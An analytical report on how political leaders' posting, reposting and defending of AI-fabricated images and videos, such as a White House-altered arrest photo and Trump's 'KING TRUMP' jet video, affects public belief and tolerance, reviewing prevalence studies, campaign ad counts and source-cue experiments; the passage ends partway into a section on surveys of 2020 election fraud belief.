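# How political leaders' endorsement affects public acceptance of AI-fabricated content

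## What counts as a leader endorsing fabricated political content?

Political leaders, parties and government offices now post images, video and audio made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Such an item is fabricated content if it shows something that did not happen. A leader endorses it by posting it, reposting it or defending it in public. Endorsement might convince people that the footage is real, persuade them of the point it makes, or only make them more willing to tolerate something they know is false. Few experiments test these effects directly, and much of the relevant evidence concerns fabricated media from other sources or ordinary false statements by politicians. Two American cases in which a president or his staff shared fabricated media show the range of what "endorsement" can mean.

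### The arrest photograph and the jet video

On January 22, 2026, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney. Days earlier, she had helped lead a protest during a service at Cities Church in St. Paul, where an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official serves as a pastor. According to an Associated Press fact check in The Republic, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a genuine photograph of the arrest on X at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, in which Levy Armstrong has a neutral expression. At 10:54, the official White House account posted a version altered to show her in tears. The badge on the person behind her and the lights through the curtain are in the same place in both images, which shows that they come from the same photograph. The White House caption, in capitals, called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating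 church riots". Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* found no watermark or other sign of editing in the image, and noted that the change was noticeable only when compared with the earlier version. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) added that Levy Armstrong's skin also appears darker. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reported that she does not appear to cry in more than seven minutes of video her husband filmed of the arrest. In the same video, an agent assures her that his own footage will not go on Twitter: "We don't want to create a false narrative." Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley,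 told CBS News that the editor had probably used AI, though later watermark checks gave inconsistent results.

White House staff defended the post without claiming the picture was genuine. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, accused critics on X of defending "perpetrators of heinous crimes" and added, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Levy Armstrong's attorney, Jordan Kushner, said the post prejudiced potential jurors. He soon cited it in a court filing as evidence of the government's bad faith, according to The New Republic's *White House's AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. According to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026), the prosecution covered 38 people by November 2026 and was still pending, with dozens of motions before the court, many of them to dismiss charges.

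In the other case, viewers don't need a forensic expert to tell that the video is fake. On October 18, 2025, the day of nationwide "No Kings" protests against his administration, Donald Trump posted a short video on his platform, Truth Social. It shows him in a crown, flying a fighter jet with "KING TRUMP" on its side and dumping brown sludge on protesters, to the song "Danger Zone" from *Top Gun*. Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025) noted that a watermark credits another account, @XERIAS_X. Asked about the video two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Trump was "using satire to make a point". Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) reported his remark and a jeering post from the White House communications director, Steven Cheung. When the singer Kenny Loggins objected to the use of his song, the White House sent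 the Associated Press a still from *Top Gun* with a joke caption.

### Kinds of content

The main difference between the two items is plausibility. A viewer could believe that someone wept when agents arrested them, but not that a president dropped sewage on Times Square. Plausibility is separate from photographic quality. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), which surveys AI material on TikTok and Instagram, points out that most of the satire of authority figures it describes looks photorealistic, but its subjects are too implausible to pass as real.

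Realistic deception is fabricated content that convincingly shows a plausible event and carries no notice of its origin. Satire or fantasy shows an event that viewers should recognise as invented. Altered real footage changes or adds to a genuine recording, and it overlaps with both other categories. The arrest photograph is altered real footage that works as realistic deception. Even the jet video includes real footage, which the left-wing influencer Harry Sisson filmed at the New York protest, according to Mediaite's *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Video in Which He Airdrops Feces*. Academic usage reflects this overlap. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), a review of published definitions, codes each one for whether it requires deception and, separately, for whether the change is targeted or holistic.

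Some posts combine authentic and fabricated material. In July 2025 Trump posted a video that, according to DW, opens with authentic clips of Barack Obama and other Democrats saying that "no one is above the law", then cuts to an AI-generated arrest of Obama in the Oval Office. That October, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee used AI-generated footage to show the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a real quotation of his, "every day gets better", with a tiny AI notice in the corner.

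*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) offers a finer scheme, based on interviews in Taiwan and India with people who make or check political content. It classifies items by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal promotes or degrades its subject. A degrading item is a "deep roast" if the use of AI is obvious and a "deep fake" if it is hidden. A promotional item whose use of AI is obvious is a "soft fake". An "auth fake" is a hidden use of AI that the subject has authorised, such as dubbing a candidate's speech into another language. Under this scheme, the arrest photograph is a deep fake, and the jet video is both a soft fake of Trump and a deep roast of Sisson.

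The weak point of any such scheme is the word "obvious", because viewers differ in what they find obvious. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, said "terminally online" people would instantly recognise the arrest photograph as a meme, while their grandparents might not, because it looks real. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, found the photograph's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the administration's earlier cartoons, and thought that calling it a meme was probably meant to deflect criticism. Both spoke to Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*. An earlier White House post also showed a political opponent, Senator Elizabeth Warren, in tears, but she was dressed as Madonna in the film *Evita*. Viewers could tell from the costume how to interpret the tears,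 and the arrest photograph has no similar cue.

### Creating, reposting and defending

Leaders also differ in how directly they are involved with the content. The White House account appears to have been the first to post the tearful photograph online, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), which suggests that the president's own staff made it or at least published it first. Vance then reposted it, and Dorr defended it. By contrast, a stranger seems to have made the jet video. Trump posted it without comment, and Johnson, who had no part in posting it, publicly defended it.

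Reposting is the hardest of these acts to interpret. The philosopher Marsili, in *Retweeting*, argues that a repost does not by itself express agreement. A person can repost a message and then explain that he disagrees with it, but it makes no sense to say "I agree that peas are legumes, but I don't believe it." Readers still presume agreement, because passing on a factual claim implies that it deserves attention, and a factual claim normally deserves attention only if it is true. A comment, a joke or a later denial can cancel the presumption, and Marsili observes that politicians often use this to escape responsibility for what they have shared. The link between reposting and agreement is even weaker for images, since on this account a person who reposts an image asserts nothing and only presents it as worth looking at.

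*The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025) documents how Trump and his staff have repeatedly distanced him from posts in this way. When a reporter asked about an AI image of Trump as pope, which his account and the White House's had both posted, he said he had nothing to do with it: "Somebody did it in fun." In September 2025 he shared, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment promoting "medbeds", imaginary beds that supposedly cure diseases. His press secretary explained that he likes to repost what he sees other people post.

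Marsili reserves the word "endorsement" for expressed agreement. To study how the public reacts, one needs the wider sense, in which posting, reposting and defending all count whatever the leader privately thinks, because followers see the post and can only guess at the thought. But the three acts do not give followers the same information. A bare repost leaves them to work out whether the leader believes the content, finds it funny or wants to annoy someone. A defence often settles that, and in both cases here the defenders called the content a meme or satire and made no attempt to pass it off as genuine. (Democrats can do this too: Representative Jared Moskowitz answered Johnson with an AI video of feces landing on the speaker's head, and called it "satire", as The Independent's *Democrat posts video of poop on Mike Johnson's head* reported.)

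An office can deliberately ask the public to excuse some images as memes and to trust others as evidence, as a White House spokesperson did in an email to NOTUS. The spokesperson wrote that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message", but that the pictures of immigration detainees Trump had shown to reporters that week "were not digitally altered".

### Three things that "acceptance" can mean

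A viewer of the arrest photograph can respond to it in three separate ways.

Authenticity belief is the belief that an image, video or recording is a genuine record of an event. Here, it is the belief that a camera captured Levy Armstrong weeping.

Claim belief means believing that what the content says or implies about the world is true, whether or not the footage is genuine. The photograph implies that she was distressed. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence attorney, told The Intercept that it makes her look "weak and scared" and that some people may read this as guilt. The caption also claims that there were riots and that she orchestrated them.

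Tolerance means judging it acceptable to share content that one knows or suspects is fabricated, or declining to penalise the person who shared it.

These can occur in any combination, and the table gives a possible line of thought for each. The viewers are invented, but their reasoning is coherent. Even someone who believes the photograph is genuine can have a view on whether a fake would be acceptable, because users on X were loudly calling it a fake and that person may think, "So what if it were?"

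| What the viewer believes | Tolerates the post | Does not tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Photo genuine, woman distressed | She wept, and a touched-up picture would have been fair too. | She wept. Had the White House faked it, that would be a scandal. |
| Photo genuine, woman not distressed | She put the tears on for the cameras, and I don't care if they edit their pictures. | She put the tears on, but if the picture turns out to be doctored, someone should resign. |
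| Photo altered, woman distressed | They added the tears, but she was frightened, so it is close enough. | She probably was frightened. They still had no business adding tears. |
| Photo altered, woman not distressed | She was calm. It's a joke. | She was calm, and this is a smear. |

The third row matters most, because a fact check that only shows an image is altered leaves claim belief intact. Satire can have the same effect. Trump's most widely shared AI post of his second term, as of October 2025, was a video that put a sombrero and a handlebar moustache on the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Hardly anyone could have thought Jeffries really wore them. But Tuquero points out that the video also falsely claimed Democrats had shut down the government to give illegal immigrants free healthcare, and a viewer could recognize the joke and still believe that claim. One Indian political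 consultant told Daepp and colleagues that he had made an AI image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real, and that the message still got through.

The jet video is harder to classify because its message is unclear. Johnson said it made a point but didn't say what the point was. If the point is contempt for the protesters, little in the video could be true or false, so a study could mostly measure only whether people tolerate it.

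A report that the public "accepts" a leader's fabrication is hard to interpret without knowing what the poll asked. Asking whether a picture is real measures belief in its authenticity, while asking whether the president should have posted it measures tolerance. "Is it accurate?" is more ambiguous than either question because respondents may be judging whether the picture is authentic or whether what it implies about the person shown is true.

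The remedies also differ. People who mistakenly believe the content is authentic need information about the file. This could be a label, which is a visible notice on the post that it was made with AI or may mislead. It could also be a provenance record, which is machine-readable information about how the file was made and edited, carried in signed metadata or a watermark. A third option is the original picture, which Noem had already posted in this case. A label on the jet video would tell almost nobody anything new.

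Correcting a false belief about an event requires evidence about the event itself. The husband's video provides this for the arrest because it shows how Levy Armstrong behaved over several minutes, not just that someone edited one frame. An AI label can even mislead viewers about what happened. The notice on the Schumer advertisement is correct about the imagery, but a viewer might wrongly conclude from it that Schumer never said the words.

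Neither labels nor fact checks do much to reduce tolerance of fabricated content, since viewers who tolerate it may already know the information in them. The remaining options are arguments about how officials should behave and penalties from voters, platforms or courts. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept that he would work to stop such a post from being repeated, but he did not think a judge in this case would dismiss the charges or impose any meaningful sanction over it.

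## How often do political leaders share such content, and who sees it?

Researchers have counted AI-generated material in candidates' posts, campaign advertising and ordinary users' feeds. Most of these counts also include material that isn't fabricated, such as a policy page drafted by a chatbot or an obviously symbolic illustration. They therefore measure how common AI tools have become, and are only indirect evidence of how often leaders share scenes that never took place.

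### Candidates' posts

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for the websites, X accounts and campaign emails of 12,977 people who ran for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general or mayor in the United States between 2023 and 2025. They ran the text through Pangram, a commercial detector, and counted passages it rated as AI-written or mixed. They checked the images with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. The tools flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 104,600 images, nearly all of them from X.

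The researchers scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). The average score rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures. In mayoral races, the significant rise came a year earlier. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers. Republicans scored about 5% higher than Democrats, a gap of only 0.003 on the scale.

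Hardly anyone disclosed the use of AI. Two of the researchers manually checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no notice from the candidate or the platform on any of them. One of the websites mentioned AI-made content but did not specify which content it meant. Most state disclosure laws cover only "materially deceptive" material, so a missing notice did not necessarily break the law.

The 6.1% figure for images is uncertain. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures that an earlier study had labelled, half of them as AI-made. The detector missed about a third of the AI-made pictures (16.5% of the total) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the ordinary ones (5.2% of the total). At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 10% of the candidates' images even if no candidate had used AI, which is more than it actually flagged. The rate must therefore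 have been lower on campaign images, but the study doesn't provide a way to tell how much lower. The true share could be below 6.1% or, because the detector misses many AI pictures, above it.

The finding on disclosure is more reliable. Some of the 505 images were presumably ordinary photographs that needed no notice, but even if half were, about 250 AI images would remain without one. The rise over time is also fairly reliable if the detectors' error rate was similar each year. However, the study doesn't cover videos or presidents' staff, and both cases in the previous section involved one or the other.

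### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

The campaigns spent their money on video. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began reporting on AI-made ads in May 2026 (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026) and published a longer list in September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the project's October update. The last figure in the table comes from the journalism institute Poynter, as reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

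| Reported in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads with no AI notice | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | at least $19.7 million | – | – |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| October (to October 11) | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% | 81% |
| November 12 | – | $187 million | – | 90% |

The project had detected less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. The increase is real, but the project called its AI count "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so the ratio of more than 3,000 to one that Deck reported depends partly on how thoroughly anyone was looking in 2024.

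The project's staff find these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals themselves. They say their count is too low. The true share of AI ads without a disclaimer is also probably higher than 70%, because staff can easily find ads that carry one but may miss subtle AI footage in ads that don't.

Many of the listed ads contain no significant fabrication. As Rogelberg noted, campaigns use AI for anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. An ad from Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican candidate for the US Senate, is at the far end of that range. It shows an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave. Talarico replied, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." Paxton's own campaign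 released the ad, so it is a clear case of a politician endorsing fabricated content. Other AI ads came from outside groups. Ads from one group, Citizens for Sanity, had drawn roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22, according to PolitiFact. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so fewer people probably saw the ads.

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans lead in AI advertising because their party takes a more favourable view of the technology and their voters are less likely to object to it. Polling shows that Republicans are less hostile to AI than Democrats are, but still lean against it. In a Siena/New York Times survey from May 2026, 22% of Republicans called AI "mostly good" and 27% "mostly bad", against 14% and 42% of Democrats, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

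### What ordinary users post and see

Two social media studies tracked AI images from all kinds of accounts, so they concern media from sources other than leaders, whether fabricated or merely made with AI.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, collected 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit between April 24 and 29, 2025, around the federal vote on April 28. Their detector flagged 5.9% of the images as "deepfakes", a term they use for any AI-generated image, including art. Some of the non-political ones were simple logo edits. In an earlier test on 1,220 hand-checked images from the same data, the detector correctly classified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. If those rates hold for the full set, the true share is about 6.6%, so this estimate is much more reliable than the one for American candidates.

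Right-leaning accounts shared AI images more often than left-leaning ones (9.2% of their image posts against 3.9%). Part of that gap arises because more than half of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where AI images were rare regardless of leaning, while nearly all the right-leaning posts were on X. On X alone, the gap narrows to 9.7% against 6.5%, and on Bluesky left-leaning accounts shared AI images very slightly more often. A language model assigned these leanings from each user's five most recent posts and often returned "unknown".

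AI images made up 7.9% of the study's sampled posts on X but drew only 0.5% of the views, counted six months later. Politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. About half of all the AI images were benign or non-political. The accounts that posted the most AI images had small followings, and accounts with many followers posted few. Realistic images that mimicked news photographs were relatively rare, but they attracted more views than other political types, such as defamatory or hateful images. The White House's altered arrest photograph would belong in this category.

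The 0.1% figure is not a sound estimate for leaders. Livernoche and colleagues left out retweets, which are one of the main ways politicians endorse other people's images. The low view counts they found also come from an election in which prominent accounts mostly did not share such content. An image reaches a very different audience when a head of government posts it than when an obscure account does, and the Canadian data contain mainly images from obscure accounts.

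The other study, *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US presidential election. Whether an image was a meme predicted engagement better than whether AI had made it. AI-made memes also drew more engagement than one would expect from adding the separate effects of being a meme and being AI-made. Democratic-leaning users tended to use AI images to support their own side, while Republican-leaning users more often used them to attack the other side. Both groups generally chose synthetic faces that looked happier than those in real photographs.

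Engagement is weak evidence of belief in either study. Users may like a meme because they find it funny, and viewers may include opponents who go on to criticize it.

### Trump and other leaders

The American counts of posts and ads leave out Donald Trump, the best-known sharer of fabricated content. The survey of candidates did not include presidential races, the Wesleyan figures cover only paid advertising, and the Instagram data predate his second term. The only record of his sharing is of individual posts. By September 2026 there were enough of them for an Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself* (2026), to contrast their "fantastical vision" with his difficulties with inflation, manufacturing and Iran. He also posts attacks on opponents, which Tuquero documented in 2025. Without a full count, nobody can say whether self-promotion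 or attacks are more common, or how the balance has changed.

Candidates for state and local office have taken up the same playful style. Cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, worked more like memes than deepfakes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). A Republican campaign for governor of New York called its AI ad satire after state Democrats asked election officials to investigate the ad for allegedly lacking a required label.

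Evidence on leaders outside the United States is thinner. Daepp and colleagues interviewed political consultants in India who produce promotional and mocking AI content, but interviews cannot establish how often party leaders share it. The Canadian study does not identify politicians' accounts separately. The figures on frequency therefore describe American candidates and campaigns, and there is no good reason to assume they hold in other countries.

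### Does the leader's post create the audience?

Any observational comparison of content that leaders share with content that they don't has a selection problem, because leaders don't choose what to share at random. If the AI videos Trump reposted had ten times as many views as similar videos he ignored, his reposts might not be the reason. He or his staff may pick videos that are already popular, or that are funny enough to become popular without help.

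The Instagram results illustrate this concern. If AI memes attract more engagement whoever posts them, and leaders prefer to post memes, then leaders' posts will look influential even if the leader adds no engagement. Timing is also hard to separate from a leader's influence. Trump posted the jet video on the day of the "No Kings" protests, when people were already looking for material about them.

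Researchers could better estimate how much reach a leader's repost adds to a video by recording its views hour by hour before and after the repost, and comparing them with views of other videos by the same creator that were spreading at the same pace. The leader might still have chosen that video for a quality the comparison didn't account for. View counts on the original post would also leave out people who saw the video in news coverage, many of whom are told at the same time that it is fake.

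To learn what viewers believed, researchers need to ask people, because even a perfect estimate of reach measures only exposure. Preferably, they would first choose at random which people see the leader's name on the content.

### The case that AI's effects are overstated

Before the 2026 campaign, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argued that commentators had greatly overestimated generative AI's effect on elections. More false content has no effect unless people see it, and attention is scarce. Better quality also matters little, because people who want a false story will accept a crude one, and because they judge content largely by its source. Political persuasion is hard by any means. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on general-election vote choices, and an eight-month trial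 in which about 1.7 million voters received an average of 754 ads each, with minimal impact.

The Canadian figures fit this argument well, and the 2026 spending is only weak evidence against it. By May, the Wesleyan project had found $19.7 million in spending on AI ads, roughly 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on ads in congressional and governors' races. The share probably rose later, but the spending shows that campaigns expected AI ads to work or found them cheap to make, and neither is evidence that the ads changed votes.

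Two steps in the argument of *Don't Panic (Yet)* are weaker when a leader shares the content. First, a president already has the audience that an anonymous account lacks, and a well-funded campaign can buy one. Second, the paper relies on the idea that trusted sources avoid misleading AI content because exposure would ruin most of them. That may be true of news organisations, but the White House responded to the exposure of its arrest photograph by promising more memes. Simon and Altay do allow for such politicians, listing "politicians' willingness to misinform, lie, and break other norms" among the forces that mattered more than AI in recent elections. On that view, a fabricated video from a president is dangerous mainly because the president is willing to mislead people, and AI only makes the video cheaper to produce.

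In an October 2026 Scripps News/Talker Research poll, 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign, according to *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026). Another copy of the story, *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026), last updated about an hour earlier, put the figure at 40%. Either figure is compatible with Simon and Altay's argument, since a person can mistake a fake ad for real footage and still vote as planned. The poll is also an uncertain measure of how many people believed fake ads were real. People can only report a deception they later discovered, so the 43% leaves out anyone who still thinks a fake ad was genuine. Others may have counted an ad that only briefly confused them, or a real one that they wrongly took for AI.

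## Does a leader's word make a false claim more believable?

People judge a claim partly by who makes it or passes it on. Psychologists call this information a source cue. To measure its effect, they show the same claim to two randomly chosen groups and give only one group the source's name. The main experiments of this kind with political leaders predate AI-fabricated media. They tested ordinary false statements by politicians, usually a sentence of text, so they can show how much a leader's name adds to belief in a claim but not how the name combines with a convincing picture.

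### Eight statements by Donald Trump

Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, ran their main experiment in November 2015, when Trump was one of 14 candidates for the Republican nomination. They took four false statements from his campaign, such as that vaccines cause autism, and four true ones, such as that the United States had spent $2 trillion on the Iraq war. Some participants read all eight statements attributed to Trump, and the others read them with no name attached. Everyone rated each statement from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). They then read a short explanation of why it was true or false, citing a non-partisan source, and rated it again either immediately or a week later.

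The final sample was 1,776 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The analysis covered 1,015 Democrats and 535 Republicans. Of the Republicans, 323 counted as Trump supporters because they rated their likelihood of voting for him at 5 or more out of 10.

Attributing the false statements to Trump raised his supporters' belief in them, lowered Democrats' belief, and made no detectable difference among Republicans who did not support him. According to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology press release, carried by PsyPost as *Study shows how information sources affect voters* (2017), Republicans' average belief in the false statements was about 4.5 without his name and about 6 with it. The release gives these scores for Republicans in general, although the paper found the increase only among Trump's supporters.

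The true statements produced a similar split. Supporters believed them more when they saw Trump's name, while Democrats' average belief fell from about 7 to about 6. His name therefore shifted belief whether or not a statement was true, and it made Democrats less accurate about his true statements. The effect was modest, however. For the false statements, the difference in belief between the three groups was larger (a partial eta-squared, a standard measure of effect size, of 0.13) than the difference in how his name affected them (0.04). The experiment may have understated the effect of his name, because the statements came from a heavily reported campaign and some people who saw no name could have guessed who made them.

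The corrections worked on both parties, though some of the improvement had faded after a week. Trump supporters' voting intentions barely changed. Even the supporters who changed their beliefs most did not become less likely to vote for him, so a supporter could accept that he was wrong about vaccines and still plan to vote for him. Participants also learned that four of his statements were true, which may have offset the damage.

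### Tests with other leaders

Swire and colleagues ran a second experiment in July 2016 with a more diverse national sample of 960 people. Trump's supporters again believed his statements more than other participants did. But every statement was attributed to him, so the experiment could not show how much his name affected belief.

Later studies in the same series have a similar gap. Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Does truth matter to voters?*, gave 370 Australians statements by either Bill Shorten or Malcolm Turnbull, who then led the main parties of the left and right. In the United States, 1,500 people read statements by either Trump or Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Northeastern University's *Learning that Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump lied doesn't change supporters' opinions*. Both studies examined what happens when fact-checks correct more of a leader's statements than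 they confirm. They extend the findings on corrections to other leaders, but within this series the evidence on the effect of adding a leader's name still comes from one experiment with one unusually divisive politician.

A leader who reposts a video is its sharer, not its original speaker. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* describes an experiment closer to this situation, in which participants were more likely to trust information if a prominent person they already trusted had shared it. Telling them afterwards whether the article came from a real or a fake news outlet did not change their trust. This suggests that a trusted sharer can outweigh a doubtful origin, at least for news articles.

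Experiments also find that claims of election fraud affect the people who read them. In *Trump and Trust*, people who read such claims, even when no evidence was given, expressed significantly more negative attitudes toward elections and democracy. Studies that followed the same voters through a real campaign have less clear results. *Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* reviews two such studies of the 2016 election. Trump's voters did not measurably lose confidence in elections while he was alleging fraud, and their belief in illicit voting declined after he won.

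The two kinds of result are compatible because an experiment isolates one message, while voters in 2016 had already heard Trump's claim many times and then saw their candidate win. But the contrast suggests that an effect measured minutes after someone reads a sentence may differ from the effect of a leader's posts over months. As Lyons and Workman (2022) pointed out, earlier fraud experiments also used real messages from Republicans, so they provide little evidence about how Democrats respond to such claims from their own side.

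### Why a name can count as evidence

It can be rational to believe a claim more because a trusted person vouches for it. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the initial odds that a clip is genuine (the chance that it is genuine divided by the chance that it is fake) by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the leader would share the clip if it were genuine, divided by the probability that he would share it if it were fake.

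In this example with invented numbers, two people see a clip with no name attached, and each gives it a 40% chance of being genuine, or odds of 2 to 3. They then learn that a political leader posted it.

- The supporter thinks the leader is three times as likely to share such a clip if it is genuine. The odds become 6 to 3, which is a 67% chance.
- The opponent thinks the leader is half as likely to share it if it is genuine. The odds become 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance.

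The two people agreed about the claim before they saw the leader's name, and now they are 42 points apart. Neither has reasoned badly, so if one of them is wrong, that person has misjudged the leader.

The same arithmetic gives rough ratios for the 2015 results. If a score of 4.5 out of 10 means a 45% chance, a rise to 60% implies that Republicans thought Trump about 1.8 times as likely to make a statement if it was true as if it was false. Democrats' fall from 70% to 60% on the true statements implies a ratio of about 0.64. These figures are approximate because the scale did not measure probabilities and averages hide a lot of variation, but they suggest that the supporter's ratio of three in the example is somewhat high.

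A ratio below one requires more than ordinary distrust. Someone who thinks a leader doesn't care whether his posts are true should treat them as no evidence either way. They should believe a clip less only if they think he is more likely to post it if it is fake than if it is real, perhaps because he takes his videos from accounts that specialise in fakes. Swire and colleagues allowed that the Democrats' response "could reflect rational updating" given Trump's record, but thought it could equally be a bias like the Republicans'.

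If a leader is known to share fakes freely, he is about as likely to post a useful clip whether or not it is genuine. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so his endorsement should no longer make supporters more confident that the clip is genuine. A supporter who gave it a 40% chance of being genuine before he posted it would stay at about 40%. Supporters may still tolerate the fakes, because they can have moral reasons for excusing an image they know is fake.

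This prediction depends on supporters learning about the leader's record and taking it into account. The Australian experiment suggests that they can. When participants saw four corrections for every confirmed statement, they lowered their estimate of how often the leader was accurate, and their support for him fell. With equal numbers of each, neither changed. But Aird and colleagues showed participants the corrections, and a supporter who never sees a fact-check has no reason to revise that estimate.

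A leader's post can also be stronger evidence for the underlying claim than for the authenticity of the image, or the reverse. A supporter might think the White House would retouch a photograph but wouldn't accuse someone of orchestrating riots without good grounds. For that person, the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest is no evidence that she wept, but the post is still evidence for its caption. A reputation for fakes could therefore stop a leader from influencing whether people believe an image is authentic, but mostly preserve his influence on whether they believe the claim.

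Further endorsements from the leader's allies often add less evidence than they seem to. JD Vance reposted the arrest photograph after the White House published it. If the supporter in the example gave a second endorsement the same threefold weight as the first, the estimate would rise from 67% to 86%. That rise would be justified only if the second person had separate information about the clip, because a repost based only on trust in the original post adds no evidence.

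Bayes' rule cannot explain where a person's ratio comes from. A supporter may have compared the leader's past statements with the facts, or may just assume that people on his own side tell the truth. Either would produce the 2015 results. Trump's name did not raise belief in his false statements among Republicans who did not support him, which suggests that trust in Trump mattered more than the party label. Trust in him and party loyalty were easier to separate when he was one of 14 candidates than they are now.

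### Did supporters mean what they said?

The rise from 4.5 to 6 might not entirely reflect greater belief. Swire and colleagues paid participants a flat 85 cents, plus 50 cents for returning after a week, so wrong answers didn't reduce their pay. The researchers asked people who saw Trump's name whether they believed "Trump's statement to be true", and a supporter could give a high score simply to back him. This is called expressive responding, which means answering a survey to show loyalty to one's side rather than to report one's actual belief. It can make people who only tolerate a falsehood appear to believe it.

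Loyalty is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Trump's supporters lowered their ratings of his false statements after reading the corrections, which someone determined to back him would have had no reason to do.

In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) distinguish between "cheerleading", in which people know or suspect the truth but misreport it, and "congenial inference", in which people are unsure and quickly settle on the answer that suits their side. Cheerleading in a survey reveals little about what someone believes on seeing a fabricated video from a leader, but congenial inference could just as easily happen when someone scrolls past the video.

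Researchers have several ways to look for expressive responding:

- **Payment for accuracy.** Some respondents earn money for correct answers. If the gap between the parties shrinks, part of it was probably not firm belief. On disputed facts, however, people may give the answer they think the researcher considers correct.
- **Honesty prompts.** The survey asks people to set aside their feelings and report what they really believe. This costs nothing and avoids the problem of guessing the researcher's view, but people can easily ignore it.
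- **Questions with an obvious answer.** If nobody who looks carefully could honestly get a question wrong, partisan errors must be insincere. Few political disputes provide such a question.
- **List experiments.** Respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. A random half sees one extra statement, and the difference in the average count gives the share who agree with it. No individual has to admit to anything, but the estimates are imprecise.

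### The inauguration photographs

The clearest evidence of insincere survey answers comes from a dispute about two genuine photographs. On the first full day of Trump's presidency in January 2017, his press secretary, Sean Spicer, claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed a much smaller crowd than at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017).

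The researchers asked half of the survey respondents which crowd picture came from which inauguration. Among Trump voters, 41% answered wrongly, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of people who had not voted. Many of these errors could be sincere, since someone who had never seen the pictures might assume that the bigger crowd was Trump's.

The other half saw the same pictures without being told which was which, and had to say only which one showed more people. 15% of Trump voters chose the obviously smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters. Carelessness should affect all three groups about equally, so roughly 12% or 13% of Trump voters seem to have knowingly given a false answer. The proportion could be higher among those who recognised the pictures, because the others had no reason to lie. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of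 Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller.

This study is closely relevant to fabricated images because it asked people what they could see in a picture after a president's press secretary had made a false claim about it. Supporters would have a similar reason to answer "yes" if a poll asked whether the White House's arrest photograph was genuine. But 85% of Trump voters gave the correct answer about the crowds, even though it contradicted his press secretary.

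### Belief in fraud in the 2020 election

In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) applied most of these methods to Trump's false claim that fraud had decided the 2020 election. They ran four Mechanical Turk surveys between November 2020 and September 2021, with 13,897 responses in total. They used honesty prompts and a list experiment, and also let people express a related opinion first, in case respondents were saying "fraud" only to complain about the result.

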